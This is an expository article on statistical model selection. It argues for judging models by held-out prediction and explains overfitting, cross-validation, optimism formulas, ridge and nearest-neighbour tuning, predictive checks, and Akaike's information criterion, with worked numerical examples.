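# Judging models by how well they predict unseen data instead of how well they fit their training data

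## Fitting past data and predicting new data

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers can judge a model by how well it fits the data used to build it or by how well it predicts unseen data. The two scores often disagree, and the model that fits best can predict very badly. Many textbook remedies, such as complexity penalties and hand-set constants, compensate for this weakness of judging by fit. Another approach is to judge models by their predictions from the start. A model that has merely memorised its data will predict new data poorly, so it scores badly without a separate penalty.

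### Models, parameters and scores

A model here is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible observation. Its parameters are the numbers in the rule that are estimated from data. For example, a model in which points scatter around a straight line has three parameters: the line's height at zero, its slope, and the width of the scatter.

Ten measurements at x = 1, 2, ..., 10 give the y-values 1.3, 1.6, 3.1, 4.5, 4.8, 5.4, 7.4, 8.0, 8.7 and 10.2. Each y-value equals x plus or minus an error of at most 0.6. The best-fitting straight line, y = 0.05 + 0.99x, is close to the true line, y = x, and has a root-mean-square error of about 0.35 on these points. A polynomial of degree nine has ten coefficients, which is enough for it to pass through all ten points exactly, so its error on them is zero.

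Statisticians compare models that give probabilities using the likelihood, which is the probability a model gives to the observed data, considered as a function of the model's parameters. For a coin that lands heads with probability p, the likelihood of a particular run of seven heads and three tails is p⁷(1 − p)³. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and higher is better. A forecaster who gave rain a probability of 0.8 scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if it rains and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it stays dry. A forecaster who gave zero probability to something that happened scores minus infinity. Logarithms turn a product of probabilities into a sum, so the log score of a data set is the sum of the log scores of its items.

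Maximum likelihood is the standard way to estimate parameters. It picks the values that give the training data the highest log score, which for the coin means p = 0.7. In *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter on programs that predict the next word, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a million-word text in which "Chinese" occurs 400 times. The maximum likelihood estimate of the word's probability is 0.0004. They add that this need not be the best estimate for other texts, since it is only the value that makes 400 occurrences in this text most probable.

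For measurements, the model gives a probability density instead of a probability. If the scatter follows a bell curve of width σ around a fitted curve of height m, the log score of one measurement y is

−½ ln(2πσ²) − (y − m)² / 2σ².

The first term lowers the score as σ grows, which penalizes vague predictions. The second term lowers the score when a prediction misses the point, and a given miss lowers it more when σ is small. With σ at its best value of 0.35, the straight line's total score for the ten points is −3.6. The polynomial passes through every point, so its second term is always zero and its score rises without limit as σ shrinks towards zero. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the polynomial over the line.

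### What counts as a prediction

A modeller estimates a model's parameters from training data, which for both curves are the ten points. The modeller keeps held-out data out of estimation and uses them only to score predictions, for example by fitting a line to eight of the points and checking it on the other two. A model's postdictive fit is how well it reproduces its training data. Its predictive performance is how well it predicts other data from the same source.

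A prediction can be about the past, so time alone does not separate prediction from postdiction. *A pragmatic justification for predictive methods* (Huegerich, 2025) quotes an example from the philosopher Malcolm Forster, in which someone picks a card, lays it face down on the table and asks you to predict whether it is a diamond. The card has already been chosen, but you are still predicting because you have to answer without seeing it.

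A model predicts an observation if nobody used that observation to arrive at the probability the model gives it; otherwise, the model postdicts it. Statistical software often prints a column of "predicted values" for the same points that produced the fit, but by this definition those are postdictions. Huegerich also objects to this loose usage in statistics. Philosophers of science, who have long disputed whether predicting evidence supports a theory more than accommodating it, now make roughly the same distinction. According to *State of the field*, which reviews that debate, already known evidence counts as predicted if scientists did not consider it when they constructed the theory.

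A model's "prediction" for a point it was fitted to depends on that point, sometimes entirely. Suppose the fourth of the ten measurements had been 5.5 instead of 4.5. The refitted line would rise by 0.13 at x = 4, while the refitted polynomial would rise by the full unit, because it passes through every point. Since the polynomial would match the fourth measurement whatever its value, the match is no evidence that the polynomial predicts new data well.

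A data point can also influence its own prediction through the modeller's choice of method. Suppose someone looks at all ten points, writes down the degree-nine polynomial with its coefficients already filled in, and offers that one curve as a method of prediction. The curve will correctly predict any point that is then held out. Huegerich answers that nobody could plausibly have chosen this curve without having seen all ten outcomes, so information about the "predicted" point has entered the method, which in machine learning is called leakage. He illustrates this with a pupil who weighs a dumbbell eight times, gets 3.0 pounds each time, and imagines wild curves through all eight readings. A huge number of those curves also pass through the ninth reading, but for each one that does, he counts 99 that miss it, and she cannot tell which are which before the ninth weighing.

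### Each point predicted from the other nine

With only ten data points, permanently setting some aside would be wasteful. Cross-validation avoids this by splitting the data repeatedly, so that each part is held out in turn while the model is fitted to the rest. With ten points, one could fit to the first five and predict the last five, then swap. Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each point from all the others, which here takes ten fits to nine points each. Even a small data set allows many such tests. Huegerich counts 100 ways to predict one of ten known points from at least eight of the others.

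In the running example, leave-one-out reverses the models' ranking by training fit. Each fit uses only nine points, which are too few to determine a polynomial of degree nine, so the fair equivalent is a polynomial of degree eight through those nine points.

| Average miss (root mean square) | Straight line | Polynomial through every training point |
|---|---|---|
| On the points used for fitting | 0.35 | 0 |
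| On each point when left out | 0.42 | 21 |

The line does slightly worse on points left out of the fit, and the polynomial does much worse. When the last point is left out, the polynomial predicts 56.8 instead of 10.2. When the first is left out, it predicts −45.3 instead of 1.3. Most of its error comes from these two ends, where the curve has data on only one side. In the middle, the two methods have similar errors. At x = 5 and x = 6 the polynomial misses by 0.37 each time, while the line misses by 0.23 and 0.66. The polynomial would have scored better than the line on a held-out set of just those two points.

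This is overfitting: the model fits the training data more closely by learning its random errors, and predicts new data less well as a result. Here the polynomial reproduces the error in every one of the ten measurements. The log score penalizes this even more heavily, because a modeller who trusted the polynomial's perfect fit would set σ close to zero, and the term (y − m)²/2σ² would then turn even a small miss on a new point into an enormous loss.

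Less extreme models show the same two faults. In another example that Huegerich adapts from Forster, the data are simulated values of a curve for x between 0 and 3.5, and the task is to predict the values from x = 2.6 onwards using only those up to x = 2.5. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the earlier values more closely than a straight line does, but the line predicts the later ones better. The line comes nearer to the later values and allows for more scatter around its predictions, whereas the polynomial's close fit to the earlier values makes it "overconfident".

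### Regularisation, smoothing and hyper-parameters

Regularisation is anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data as closely as it could, so that it predicts better. Textbooks use the word about as broadly: *Generalization*, a chapter of an online machine-learning textbook, applies it to techniques for combating overfitting in general. A common form adds a penalty to the quantity that fitting minimises. Instead of the sum of squared misses alone, the modeller minimises

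sum of squared misses + λ × sum of squared coefficients.

When λ is zero, the degree-nine polynomial still goes through every point. A larger λ penalizes large coefficients more, which makes the curve smoother. A very large λ flattens the curve so much that it misses the trend as well.

λ and the degree of the polynomial are hyper-parameters, settings that fitting to the training data does not determine. Increasing λ never improves the fit to the ten points, and raising the degree never worsens it, so choosing them by postdictive fit would always lead to no penalty and the highest available degree.

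A language model that fits its training text as closely as possible can fail on new text. If the training text contains "ruby" and "slippers" but never "ruby slippers", maximum likelihood gives "slippers" a probability of zero after "ruby". A single occurrence of the phrase in a new text then makes the log score of the whole text minus infinity. Smoothing avoids this by moving probability from events seen in the training data to rare or unseen ones. The simplest method adds one to every count, so a pair of words that never occurred is counted as occurring once.

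Adding one to every count can shift far too much probability to word pairs that never occur in the data. Jurafsky and Martin try it on 9,332 sentences put to a restaurant-information system, where "want to" occurs 608 times. After smoothing, the phrase has the probability that only 238 occurrences would have given it without smoothing. A modeller can add a smaller amount k instead, but k is a hyper-parameter whose value the modeller has to choose.

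### Two strengths of the claim

The weaker form of the claim for predictive scoring is that modellers can use a score on held-out data to choose among models or settings of a hyper-parameter. Hardly anyone who works with language models would dispute this. Jurafsky and Martin describe a model that mixes three estimates of the next word's probability, one that ignores context, one based on the previous word and one based on the previous two. The weights in the mixture are hyper-parameters. If they were chosen to fit the training text, all the weight would go to the estimate based on two words, which fits that text most closely. So the modeller fixes the three estimates and searches for the weights that give a separate, held-out text the highest probability.

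The same kind of score can rank whole models. Jurafsky and Martin trained three models on 38 million words of the Wall Street Journal, using no context, one previous word and two previous words, and tested them on another 1.5 million words. Their average log scores per word come to −6.87, −5.14 and −4.69 respectively, so the extra context here improved predictions on text the models had not seen.

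In all of this, the parameters are still fitted to training data in the ordinary way, and the held-out score is used only to check the fitted models and choose between them. The stronger form of the claim is that a held-out score can be the training objective, so that no separate penalty or smoothing rule is needed.

At first sight this looks contradictory, because data that determine the parameters are training data by definition. The way out is to score each observation with a version of the model that lacks it. If θ stands for the parameters and there are n observations, the objective is

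the sum, over i from 1 to n, of log p(observation i | all the other observations, θ).

Suppose a model predicts each word in a text from word counts in the rest of the text. A word that occurs only once then has a count of zero when the model predicts it. If the model gives unseen words no probability, one such word makes its leave-one-out log-likelihood on the training text minus infinity. Maximising this objective therefore forces the model to give unseen words some probability.

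This does not entirely remove the risk of overfitting, though. Each observation is left out of the data used to predict it, but all n predictions share the same θ, and every observation is used to choose it. That influence is slight when θ contains only one or two numbers. If θ contains thousands, the model could overfit, and the modeller would then need a penalty after all.

Huegerich reports that many machine-learning researchers consider success on held-out data reason enough to use a model, while most economists he has met regard cross-validation as an ad hoc device that more traditional statistics must justify, if it can be justified at all. Some of that justification has existed since the 1970s, when the statistician Hirotugu Akaike derived a penalty on the number of parameters by estimating how well a fitted model would predict future data.

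The following sections test both forms of the claim. The weaker form is doubtful wherever held-out scores are too noisy, or have been reused too often, to rank the candidates correctly. The stronger form fails wherever manually adding a penalty still improves the predictions of a model trained on such a score.

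## Why a model scores too well on the data it was trained on

Every observation pulls the fitted curve towards itself, slightly for the straight line in the running example and completely for the degree-nine polynomial. The curve therefore lies closer to its own training data than to new measurements taken at the same places. For squared error, a short calculation gives the exact difference.

### Optimism

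Suppose each observation yᵢ is a true mean μᵢ plus a random error with variance σ², and the errors are independent. A modeller fits a curve to n such observations, and the curve's height at the i-th input is the fitted value ŷᵢ. Now imagine repeating every measurement at the same inputs, with the same means but fresh errors, to get new values yᵢ*. The expected squared error on a new value is

E(yᵢ* − ŷᵢ)² = σ² + E(ŷᵢ − μᵢ)².

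The first term is the noise in the new measurement, and the second is the curve's own distance from the truth. The expected squared error on the old value has a third term:

E(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = σ² + E(ŷᵢ − μᵢ)² − 2 Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ).

The covariance, Cov, measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together from one data set to the next. It is positive here if an accidentally high yᵢ pulls the curve up. It is missing from the first equation because the fresh errors had no part in the fit. Subtracting the second equation from the first and averaging over the n observations gives the optimism, the expected amount by which training error flatters the model:

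optimism = (2/n) × the sum, over i from 1 to n, of Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ).

This derivation doesn't depend on the shape of the curve or the fitting method. Patil, Du and Tibshirani stress the same point in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) and trace the theorem to the statistician Bradley Efron. In *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?* (1986), Efron proved a version for yes-or-no outcomes that covers several measures of error, including the share of wrong predictions. He interpreted the formula as describing how much each observation affects its own prediction.

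Efron's opening example is a professional football player's record of 100 field-goal attempts. A two-parameter model that predicts success from distance got 31 of the 100 kicks wrong, and Efron estimated the optimism of that error rate at 0.012. When he refitted the model to 20 of the kicks, chosen at random, it got 8 wrong and the estimated optimism rose to 0.066. The model had two parameters both times, but each kick had more influence on the fit when there were fewer of them.

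### The effective number of parameters

For many methods, each fitted value is a weighted sum of the observations. The weights form a matrix H, so that ŷ = Hy, and the diagonal entry hᵢᵢ is the weight of yᵢ in its own fitted value. Statisticians call hᵢᵢ the leverage of the observation. In the running example the fourth point has a leverage of 0.13, which is how far the line rose there when that measurement rose by one unit. Since the errors are independent, Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) = σ²hᵢᵢ, and the formula becomes

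optimism = 2σ² trace(H)/n,

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a least-squares fit with p separate coefficients, the trace is exactly p. The leverages of the straight line run from 0.35 at the two end points down to 0.10 in the middle, and they add up to 2, one for the height and one for the slope.

With n = 20 observations, p = 5 coefficients and σ² = 1, the optimism is 2 × 5/20 = 0.5. If the model can represent the true curve, the expected training error is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75 and the expected error on new responses at the same inputs is 1 + 5/20 = 1.25. The five coefficients fit a quarter of the noise in the training data, which lowers the training error by 0.25. Fitting that noise also moves the curve away from the true one, which raises the error on new data by 0.25. If the model cannot represent the true curve, both expected errors rise by the same amount, so the gap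 is still 0.5.

The gap in a single data set can differ a good deal from this average. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021), a review article, fits a five-coefficient polynomial to 20 simulated points with σ² = 2. The formula gives an optimism of 1.0. In that simulation, the training error was 1.99 and the true error was 2.40, a gap of 0.41.

Dividing the sum of covariances by σ² gives the effective number of parameters, also called the effective degrees of freedom. It equals p for least squares, and it can also be calculated for methods that have no obvious parameters to count. It can differ from the nominal count. In the review's simulations, which were based on 200 transplant patients, estimates of the corresponding quantity for a 17-parameter model of yes-or-no outcomes averaged 23. The effective number is n for every model that passes through all the training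 points, so it can't be used to tell which of those models are good.

Training error can rank models wrongly because it is more optimistic for flexible models than for rigid ones. If all the models had the same effective number of parameters, it would still rank them correctly on average. One remedy is to estimate the optimism and add it to the training error. For least squares the estimate is 2σ²p/n, a correction that Colin Mallows proposed in 1973. It requires a value for the noise variance σ², which is rarely known and usually has to come from a larger model that the modeller trusts.

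### Predicting an observation without using it

Leave-one-out cross-validation needs no value for σ². For least squares it does not even need n separate fits. Write ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎ for the prediction of yᵢ by a curve fitted to the other n − 1 observations. Now put the i-th observation back, but with the value ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎ in place of yᵢ. The curve already passes through this artificial point, so refitting leaves it where it was. Next, change the artificial value to the real one. The observation moves by yᵢ − ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎, and because its weight in its own fitted value is hᵢᵢ, the curve moves at that input by

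ŷᵢ − ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎ = hᵢᵢ (yᵢ − ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎).

With eᵢ = yᵢ − ŷᵢ for the ordinary residual, rearranging gives

yᵢ − ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎ = eᵢ / (1 − hᵢᵢ).

One fit to all the data therefore gives every leave-one-out error. Including an observation with leverage hᵢᵢ in the fit pulls the curve toward it, reducing the distance between them by the fraction hᵢᵢ. Dividing the residual by 1 − hᵢᵢ restores the full distance. In the running example, the last point has a leverage of 0.35, and its residual grows from 0.24 to 0.36. The fifth point has a leverage of 0.10, and its residual grows only from 0.20 to 0.23. For the degree-nine polynomial, every residual is 0 and every leverage is 1, so the formula gives 0/0 and finding the errors requires refitting the model.

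When all observations have the same leverage, p/n, the leave-one-out error is the training error divided by (1 − p/n)². For small p/n this is close to multiplying by 1 + 2p/n, which adds about as much as Mallows's correction does. The penalty on parameters thus appears without anybody adding one. (For log scores there is a similar large-sample agreement with AIC.)

*Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions* (Stone, 1974), the paper that set out cross-validation as a general method, includes an example of this. Mervyn Stone compared four models of increasing size on data from an industrial experiment with five factors, each at two levels, and one run for each of the 32 combinations. The training errors below follow from the sums of squares he lists.

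| Model | Coefficients | Training error | Training error adjusted for coefficients | Leave-one-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean only | 1 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| Five separate factors | 6 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Also pairs of factors | 16 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| Also triples of factors | 26 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 14.4 |

The adjusted column is the standard residual mean square, which divides the sum of squared residuals by n − p instead of n. This corrects the estimate of σ², but it does not account for how fitting noise worsens new predictions, and it is still lowest for the largest model. The leave-one-out error is lowest for the model with five separate factors.

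Leave-one-out also estimates a slightly different error from the optimism formula. The figure of 1.25 above was for new responses at the old inputs. Leave-one-out estimates the error when the inputs are new as well, since the fit has not used the omitted point's input either. This error is usually larger, because some new inputs fall where the data are sparse. The 2021 review quotes a result of Rosset and Tibshirani for least squares with normally distributed inputs, which replaces the factor 2 in Mallows's correction with 2 + (p + 1)/(n − p − 1). With n = 20 and p = 5, the expected error rises from 1.25 to about 1.36.

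Leave-one-out error estimates are noisy. In the review's 20-point example, the estimate was 3.59, far above the true error of 2.40, and a single point accounted for 40% of it. Efron ran 100 simulations with 20 yes-or-no outcomes each, in which the average error rate was 0.254 on the training data and 0.342 on new data. His formula and leave-one-out both estimated this gap with little bias, but the leave-one-out estimates had more than four times the standard deviation of the formula's. He called the comparison somewhat unfair because the two methods estimate different errors. Unlike leave-one-out, his formula also relies on the model having the right form.

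### How many neighbours to average

Nearest-neighbour regression predicts the value at an input by averaging the values of the k training points closest to it. The hyper-parameter k controls how smooth the predictions are. If no two observations share an input, the closest training point to each observation is that observation itself, so k = 1 predicts the training data perfectly. Choosing k by training error therefore always gives k = 1, however noisy the data are.

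Leaving an observation out forces the method to use other points. Kanagawa (2024), in *Fast Computation of Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for k-NN Regression*, turned this into a formula. The k + 1 nearest neighbours of a training point consist of the point itself and its k nearest neighbours among the rest. It follows that

leave-one-out error with k neighbours = ((k + 1)/k)² × training error with k + 1 neighbours.

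This is the residual formula again, with a leverage of 1/(k + 1). The multiplier is 4 for k = 1, 2.25 for k = 2 and 1.21 for k = 10, so it penalizes small values of k heavily. Large values instead raise the training error on the right-hand side, because they average in distant points whose true means differ.

Kanagawa tried the method on two standard data sets. Leave-one-out chose k = 17 for predicting the progression of diabetes from body-mass index alone, and k = 21 for a set of wines with one chemical measurement as the only input. Both inputs contain many repeated values, which violates a condition of the shortcut formula, and on the wine data the shortcut gave 17 instead of 21. The scores from the shortcut and the full calculation differed only for small k, where both were poor. Azadkia (2019), in *Optimal choice of k for k-nearest neighbor regression*, proved an error bound under which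 the k chosen by leave-one-out is optimal in fairly general conditions.

### How strongly to penalise

Ridge regression is the penalised fit from the previous section, with λ as the strength of the penalty. Its fitted values are still weighted sums of the observations, but the weights depend on λ. The residual formula still holds because the penalty does not involve the data and the argument using the artificial point still works. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) uses matrix algebra to prove the formula for any set of inputs.

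Increasing λ makes the training residuals larger overall and the leverages smaller. Training error depends only on the residuals, while leave-one-out error depends on both. The best value of λ depends on the data, but if all leverages are equal at λ = 0, a slight increase always lowers the leave-one-out error, because the training error is at its minimum at λ = 0 and hardly changes, while the multipliers 1/(1 − hᵢᵢ) start to fall immediately.

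Stone gives a case simple enough to solve by hand. The task is to predict further values from the same source as y₁, ..., yₙ, and the candidate predictions are α times the mean of the data, for any number α. With only a constant to estimate, ridge regression has the same form, and a larger λ means a smaller α. Training error gives α = 1, the plain mean. Minimising the leave-one-out error gives

α = (t² − 1) / (t² + 1/(n − 1)), where t = √n × mean / standard deviation.

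With ten observations, a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, t² is 2.5 and α is 0.57, so the prediction is 0.29. If the mean were 1.58, t² would be 25 and α would be 0.96. The mean shrinks a lot when noise could easily have produced it and hardly at all otherwise. Stone put no penalty in the criterion, but he chose zero as the value to shrink towards rather than selecting it by leave-one-out.

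He also tried the idea on baseball. He predicted the rest of each player's season by mixing the average of all players with that player's own average over 45 attempts, and leave-one-out put a weight of 0.877 on the average of all players. This was a sensible amount of shrinkage. The squared errors over the rest of the season came to 0.0121, compared with 0.0146 for an established shrinkage method and 0.0120 for a predictor proposed by the statistician Robin Plackett.

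Ridge regression keeps the penalty, but the modeller no longer has to set its strength, λ. The choice can still be fragile. *Influence of single observations on the choice of the penalty parameter* (2019) points out that the chosen λ minimises a weighted sum of squared residuals, with weights that depend on leverage. A single observation far from the others can therefore strongly affect λ.

### The argument and its main condition

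The case for held-out scores can now be set out in steps.

1. The aim is to predict new observations from the same source as the training data.
2. When a procedure learns from data, each observation influences its own fitted value, and training error understates the error on new observations by (2/n) times the sum of the covariances.
3. More flexible procedures have larger covariances, so training error ranks them too high.
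4. If the observations are independent, an observation has no covariance with a prediction made without it. The expected leave-one-out error then equals the expected error on a new observation after training on n − 1 observations.
5. The procedure with the lowest expected leave-one-out error is therefore the best predictor among the candidates, for training sets of that size, and it needs no further penalty.

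The conclusion is about expected errors, but a modeller has only one data set, which gives a noisy estimate of them. The conclusion also assumes independence, which limits where it applies. For example, if a data set holds several measurements of each patient, leaving out one measurement does not remove that patient's influence on the prediction.

For a model to score too well on its training data, its predictions must also depend on that data. Stone (1977), in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion*, separates two cases. In the first, each candidate is a fixed probability distribution. Removing an observation does not change it, so its leave-one-out log score equals its ordinary log-likelihood, and choosing the best candidate is maximum likelihood. Stone remarks that this case "introduces no innovations". In the second, each candidate is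 a procedure that turns data into a distribution, and the two scores differ.

A coin that lands heads seven times in ten shows both cases. If the candidates are fixed probabilities of heads, the best leave-one-out score goes to 0.7, exactly as with maximum likelihood. Suppose instead that the candidates are recipes of the form

probability of heads = (heads + a) / (tosses + 2a),

which is the add-a-constant smoothing from the previous section. On the training data the best constant is a = 0, which gives 0.7 again. Under leave-one-out, each of the seven heads gets the probability (6 + a)/(9 + 2a), because only six other heads remain, and each of the three tails gets (2 + a)/(9 + 2a). The total log score is highest at a = 8, and applying that recipe to all ten tosses gives a probability of 15/26, or 0.58. Ten tosses are weak evidence against a fair coin, and the estimate stays close to one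 half.

The same distinction explains why leave-one-out does not prevent overfitting when a modeller searches directly over the ten coefficients of the degree-nine polynomial. Each setting of the coefficients is a fixed curve, which has the same error on a point whether or not the point is in the data, so the search still ends at the curve through all ten points. Leave-one-out reveals the overfitting only when the candidate is the procedure "fit a polynomial through the training points", which produces a new curve for each omitted point. A held-out score is therefore a way to judge a procedure for turning data into predictions, and is no better than likelihood for judging one fixed parameter value. Stone's 1974 paper calls such a procedure a prescription, and says that it is "neither true nor false" but succeeds or fails.

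Choosing among models also uses the data, so the score of the chosen model is again too optimistic. Stone illustrates this with the orbits of 27 satellites, from which physicists estimate a series of coefficients that describe the Earth's gravity. The leave-one-out error was lowest, at 1.17, with the first eight coefficients, but the choice of eight was based on data from every satellite. When Stone left each satellite out of that choice as well as out of the fit, the error rose to 1.63.

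### Checking a single model

Using the same data to fit and test a model also causes trouble when modellers check whether a single model is adequate, rather than choose among several. The posterior predictive check is a common test for Bayesian models, which start from a prior distribution over the parameters and update it with the data. The modeller draws artificial data sets from the fitted model and computes the share of them that fit the model worse than the real data do, on some chosen statistic. A share near zero counts against the model. The real data are usually the training data, but *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) uses held-out data instead.

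Checking a model against its own training data can miss a serious error. Suppose a modeller assumes normally distributed data and uses the average as the test statistic. The fitted model takes its centre from the average of the training data, so the averages of artificial datasets drawn from it scatter evenly around the real average. In large samples, the share of artificial averages above the real one is always close to 0.5, even when the data come from a Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values make the normal model badly wrong. With held-out data, the probability of rejecting the normal model in this case tends to one as the sample grows.

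Moran and colleagues then compared the two checks on three kinds of model. The first was a ridge regression with 100 coefficients and only 50 observations, in which the prior variance sets the strength of the penalty. When they made the penalty too weak, the model overfitted, and the held-out check rejected it. The check on the training data gave a share near 0.5 at every penalty strength. Two published corrections made that check's results more variable but did not help it detect the overfitting.

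The second was a topic model, which treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over words. They fitted it to 100,000 *New York Times* articles, then used half the words in each of 1,000 documents to estimate that document's mixture of topics and the other half to check the model. As they raised the number of topics to 1,000, the fit to the training words kept improving and the check on the training data never rejected the model, but the held-out check began to reject it beyond 200 topics.

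The third model was a factor model, which explains many measurements by a few hidden quantities. It was linear but was fitted to simulated data with curved relationships, so it had the wrong form and was not merely too flexible. The check on the training data rejected it 12.6% of the time, while the held-out check rejected it much more often, 63.2% of the time. The held-out check still failed to reject the wrong model in more than a third of the trials, and setting data aside for it leaves less for fitting the model.

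The held-out check also failed to reject topic models with too few topics. Such a model spreads its probability widely, so its artificial documents vary too much for real ones to stand out. Comparing held-out log scores is more likely to catch this fault, because a model that spreads its probability too widely gives less of it to the words that actually occur.

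## Akaike's criterion and its link to cross-validation

Mallows's correction applies to squared error and needs a value for the noise variance. Hirotugu Akaike, a statistician at the Institute of Statistical Mathematics in Tokyo, found a correction for the log score. This score can be used with any model that gives probabilities, and the noise variance is estimated as one more parameter. Akaike derived the correction by asking how well a fitted model would predict data not used to fit it.

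### Choosing the order of a time series

Akaike started with time series. An autoregressive model of order k predicts each value in a series from a weighted sum of the k values before it. Choosing the order by fit alone always leads to the highest one, as it does with the degree of a polynomial.

Statisticians in the 1960s usually chose the order with significance tests, which check whether a model's errors still contain a pattern that a higher order could explain. Akaike objected in 1969 that such procedures are hard to apply. T. W. Anderson had described one that was optimal in a certain sense, but the user had to fix many constants beforehand, and how to choose them remained an open problem.

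Akaike proposed to judge each order by its final prediction error. This is the expected squared error when coefficients estimated from one series predict another, independent series from the same source. If the model is right, the expected training error is about σ²(1 − k/n) and the expected error on the new series is about σ²(1 + k/n). The unknown σ² cancels in their ratio, so the modeller can estimate the final prediction error as

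training error × (n + k)/(n − k).

In the earlier example with 20 observations and five coefficients, this multiplies 0.75 by 25/15 and gives 1.25, the correct expected error on new responses. The modeller calculates the product for every order and chooses the order with the lowest value, without having to set a significance level.

### The expected log score of new data

In 1973 Akaike extended the idea from squared errors to log scores. He proposed choosing, from several estimates of a model's parameters, the one with the highest expected log score on a new, independent observation. De Leeuw (2011), in a commentary also titled *Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle*, points out that this expectation averages over chance variation in both the new observation and the training data used to compute the estimate.

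Akaike justified the log score with a measure of distance between probability distributions that Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler had brought into statistics in 1951. If f is the true distribution and g is the model, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

D(f, g) = E[ln f(X)] − E[ln g(X)],

where X is an observation drawn from f. It is the average log score that a forecaster loses by using g instead of the truth. The loss is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. For a fair coin and a model that gives heads a probability of 0.7, the divergence is ½ ln(0.5/0.7) + ½ ln(0.5/0.3), or 0.087 per toss. Over 100 independent tosses the losses add up to 8.7.

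E[ln f(X)] is the same for every model, so the model closest to the truth has the highest expected log score. A modeller who can estimate the expected log score can therefore rank models by their distance from the truth without knowing the truth.

De Leeuw finds Akaike's argument for the logarithm a bit flimsy, though he considers the result a natural measure. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari, 2013) cites a firmer reason. Apart from changes of scale and added constants, the log score is the only score that rewards forecasters for reporting the probabilities they actually believe and depends only on the probability they gave to what happened.

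### One unit per parameter

The average log score on the training data overstates the expected log score, just as training error understates the error on new data, and Akaike calculated the size of the overstatement.

Let ℓ(θ) be the total log score of the n training observations when the parameters are θ, and let L(θ) be the expected total for n new observations. Maximum likelihood picks θ̂, the peak of ℓ. The best choice for prediction is θ₀, the peak of L, which nobody knows. The amount by which training data flatter the fitted model splits into three parts:

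ℓ(θ̂) − L(θ̂) = [ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ₀)] + [ℓ(θ₀) − L(θ₀)] + [L(θ₀) − L(θ̂)].

The middle bracket averages zero because θ₀ does not depend on the training data. The first bracket is the gain on the training data, which θ̂ fits better than θ₀ does because it also fits the noise in them. The last bracket is the loss on new data, which θ̂ predicts worse than θ₀ does for the same reason.

In a model with one parameter, ℓ and L are both close to parabolas near their peaks, with the same curvature nJ, where J is the average curvature contributed by one observation. Moving a distance θ̂ − θ₀ from the peak lowers the value of either parabola by ½nJ(θ̂ − θ₀)². The gain on old data and the loss on new data both equal this amount. If the model is true and n is large, θ̂ scatters around θ₀ with variance 1/(nJ), so the gain and the loss each have an expected value of ½. These expected values don't depend on n,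 because more data increase the curvature and reduce the expected squared distance between θ̂ and θ₀ in the same proportion. With p parameters, each contributes ½ to the expected gain and ½ to the expected loss, so the total is p.

We can check this with one observation y from a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean a. Maximum likelihood estimates the mean as y itself, so the squared error on the old observation is zero. A new, independent observation y* also has variance 1, so the expected value of (y* − y)² is 2. The log score contains minus half the squared error, so the expected gap between the old and new scores is 1, and twice the gap is 2. Each observation accounts for half the gap. A forecaster who knew a would have an expected squared error of 1 on either observation. Using y instead lowers this to 0 on the old observation and raises it to 2 on the new one, which changes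 the expected log score by ½ in each case.

Subtracting p from the maximised log-likelihood corrects the flattery on average. Akaike's information criterion, AIC, is this corrected score multiplied by −2:

AIC = −2 ℓ(θ̂) + 2p.

A lower AIC is better. For an autoregressive model with normal errors, AIC is n ln(training error) + 2k plus a constant, which is almost the same as n times the logarithm of the final prediction error when k/n is small. For regression with a known noise variance σ², AIC is the sum of squared residuals divided by σ², plus 2p, plus a constant. Stone notes that choosing the model with the lowest AIC is then the same as minimising Mallows's criterion, Cp = (sum of squared residuals)/σ² − n + 2p.

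For the ten measurements in the running example, the straight line has a log-likelihood of −3.6 and three parameters, including the width of the scatter, so its AIC is 13.1. A constant has an AIC of 53.5. An extra parameter lowers the AIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. Adding a squared term to the line raises it by only 0.13, so the AIC rises to 14.9.

Akaike himself derived the formula geometrically. In de Leeuw's account, he took a large model with m parameters that contains the truth and a smaller version with k free parameters that is slightly false. Even the best parameter values for the small model lie some distance from the truth, and estimating them adds an error whose expected size, on the scale of AIC, is k. The likelihood ratio between the large and small fits estimates that distance but overstates it by m − k on average. Replacing this m − k with the estimation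 error k changes the total by 2k − m, and m is the same for all the candidates, so it doesn't affect their ranking. De Leeuw calls Akaike's work an ideas paper and not a mathematics paper, since it gives expansions without exact conditions and mixes exact with approximate equalities. Akaike and his students later supplied rigorous versions.

### Significance levels and the Whittle series

Akaike reanalysed two published time series in the 1973 paper. For the series from Jenkins and Watts, AIC gave an order of 2, the same as the original analysis. For the other, Peter Whittle had chosen an order of 4 using likelihood-ratio tests, which check whether a larger model's extra coefficients improve the log-likelihood by more than expected from chance. AIC gave an order of 65. Akaike took this as a dramatic illustration of how misleading successive tests can be.

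A sequence of tests can stop too early if the next few coefficients add little but much later ones add a lot. For example, lag 5 may be useless in a series that repeats every 60 steps. AIC compares all the orders on one scale, so a run of coefficients that add little does not end the search.

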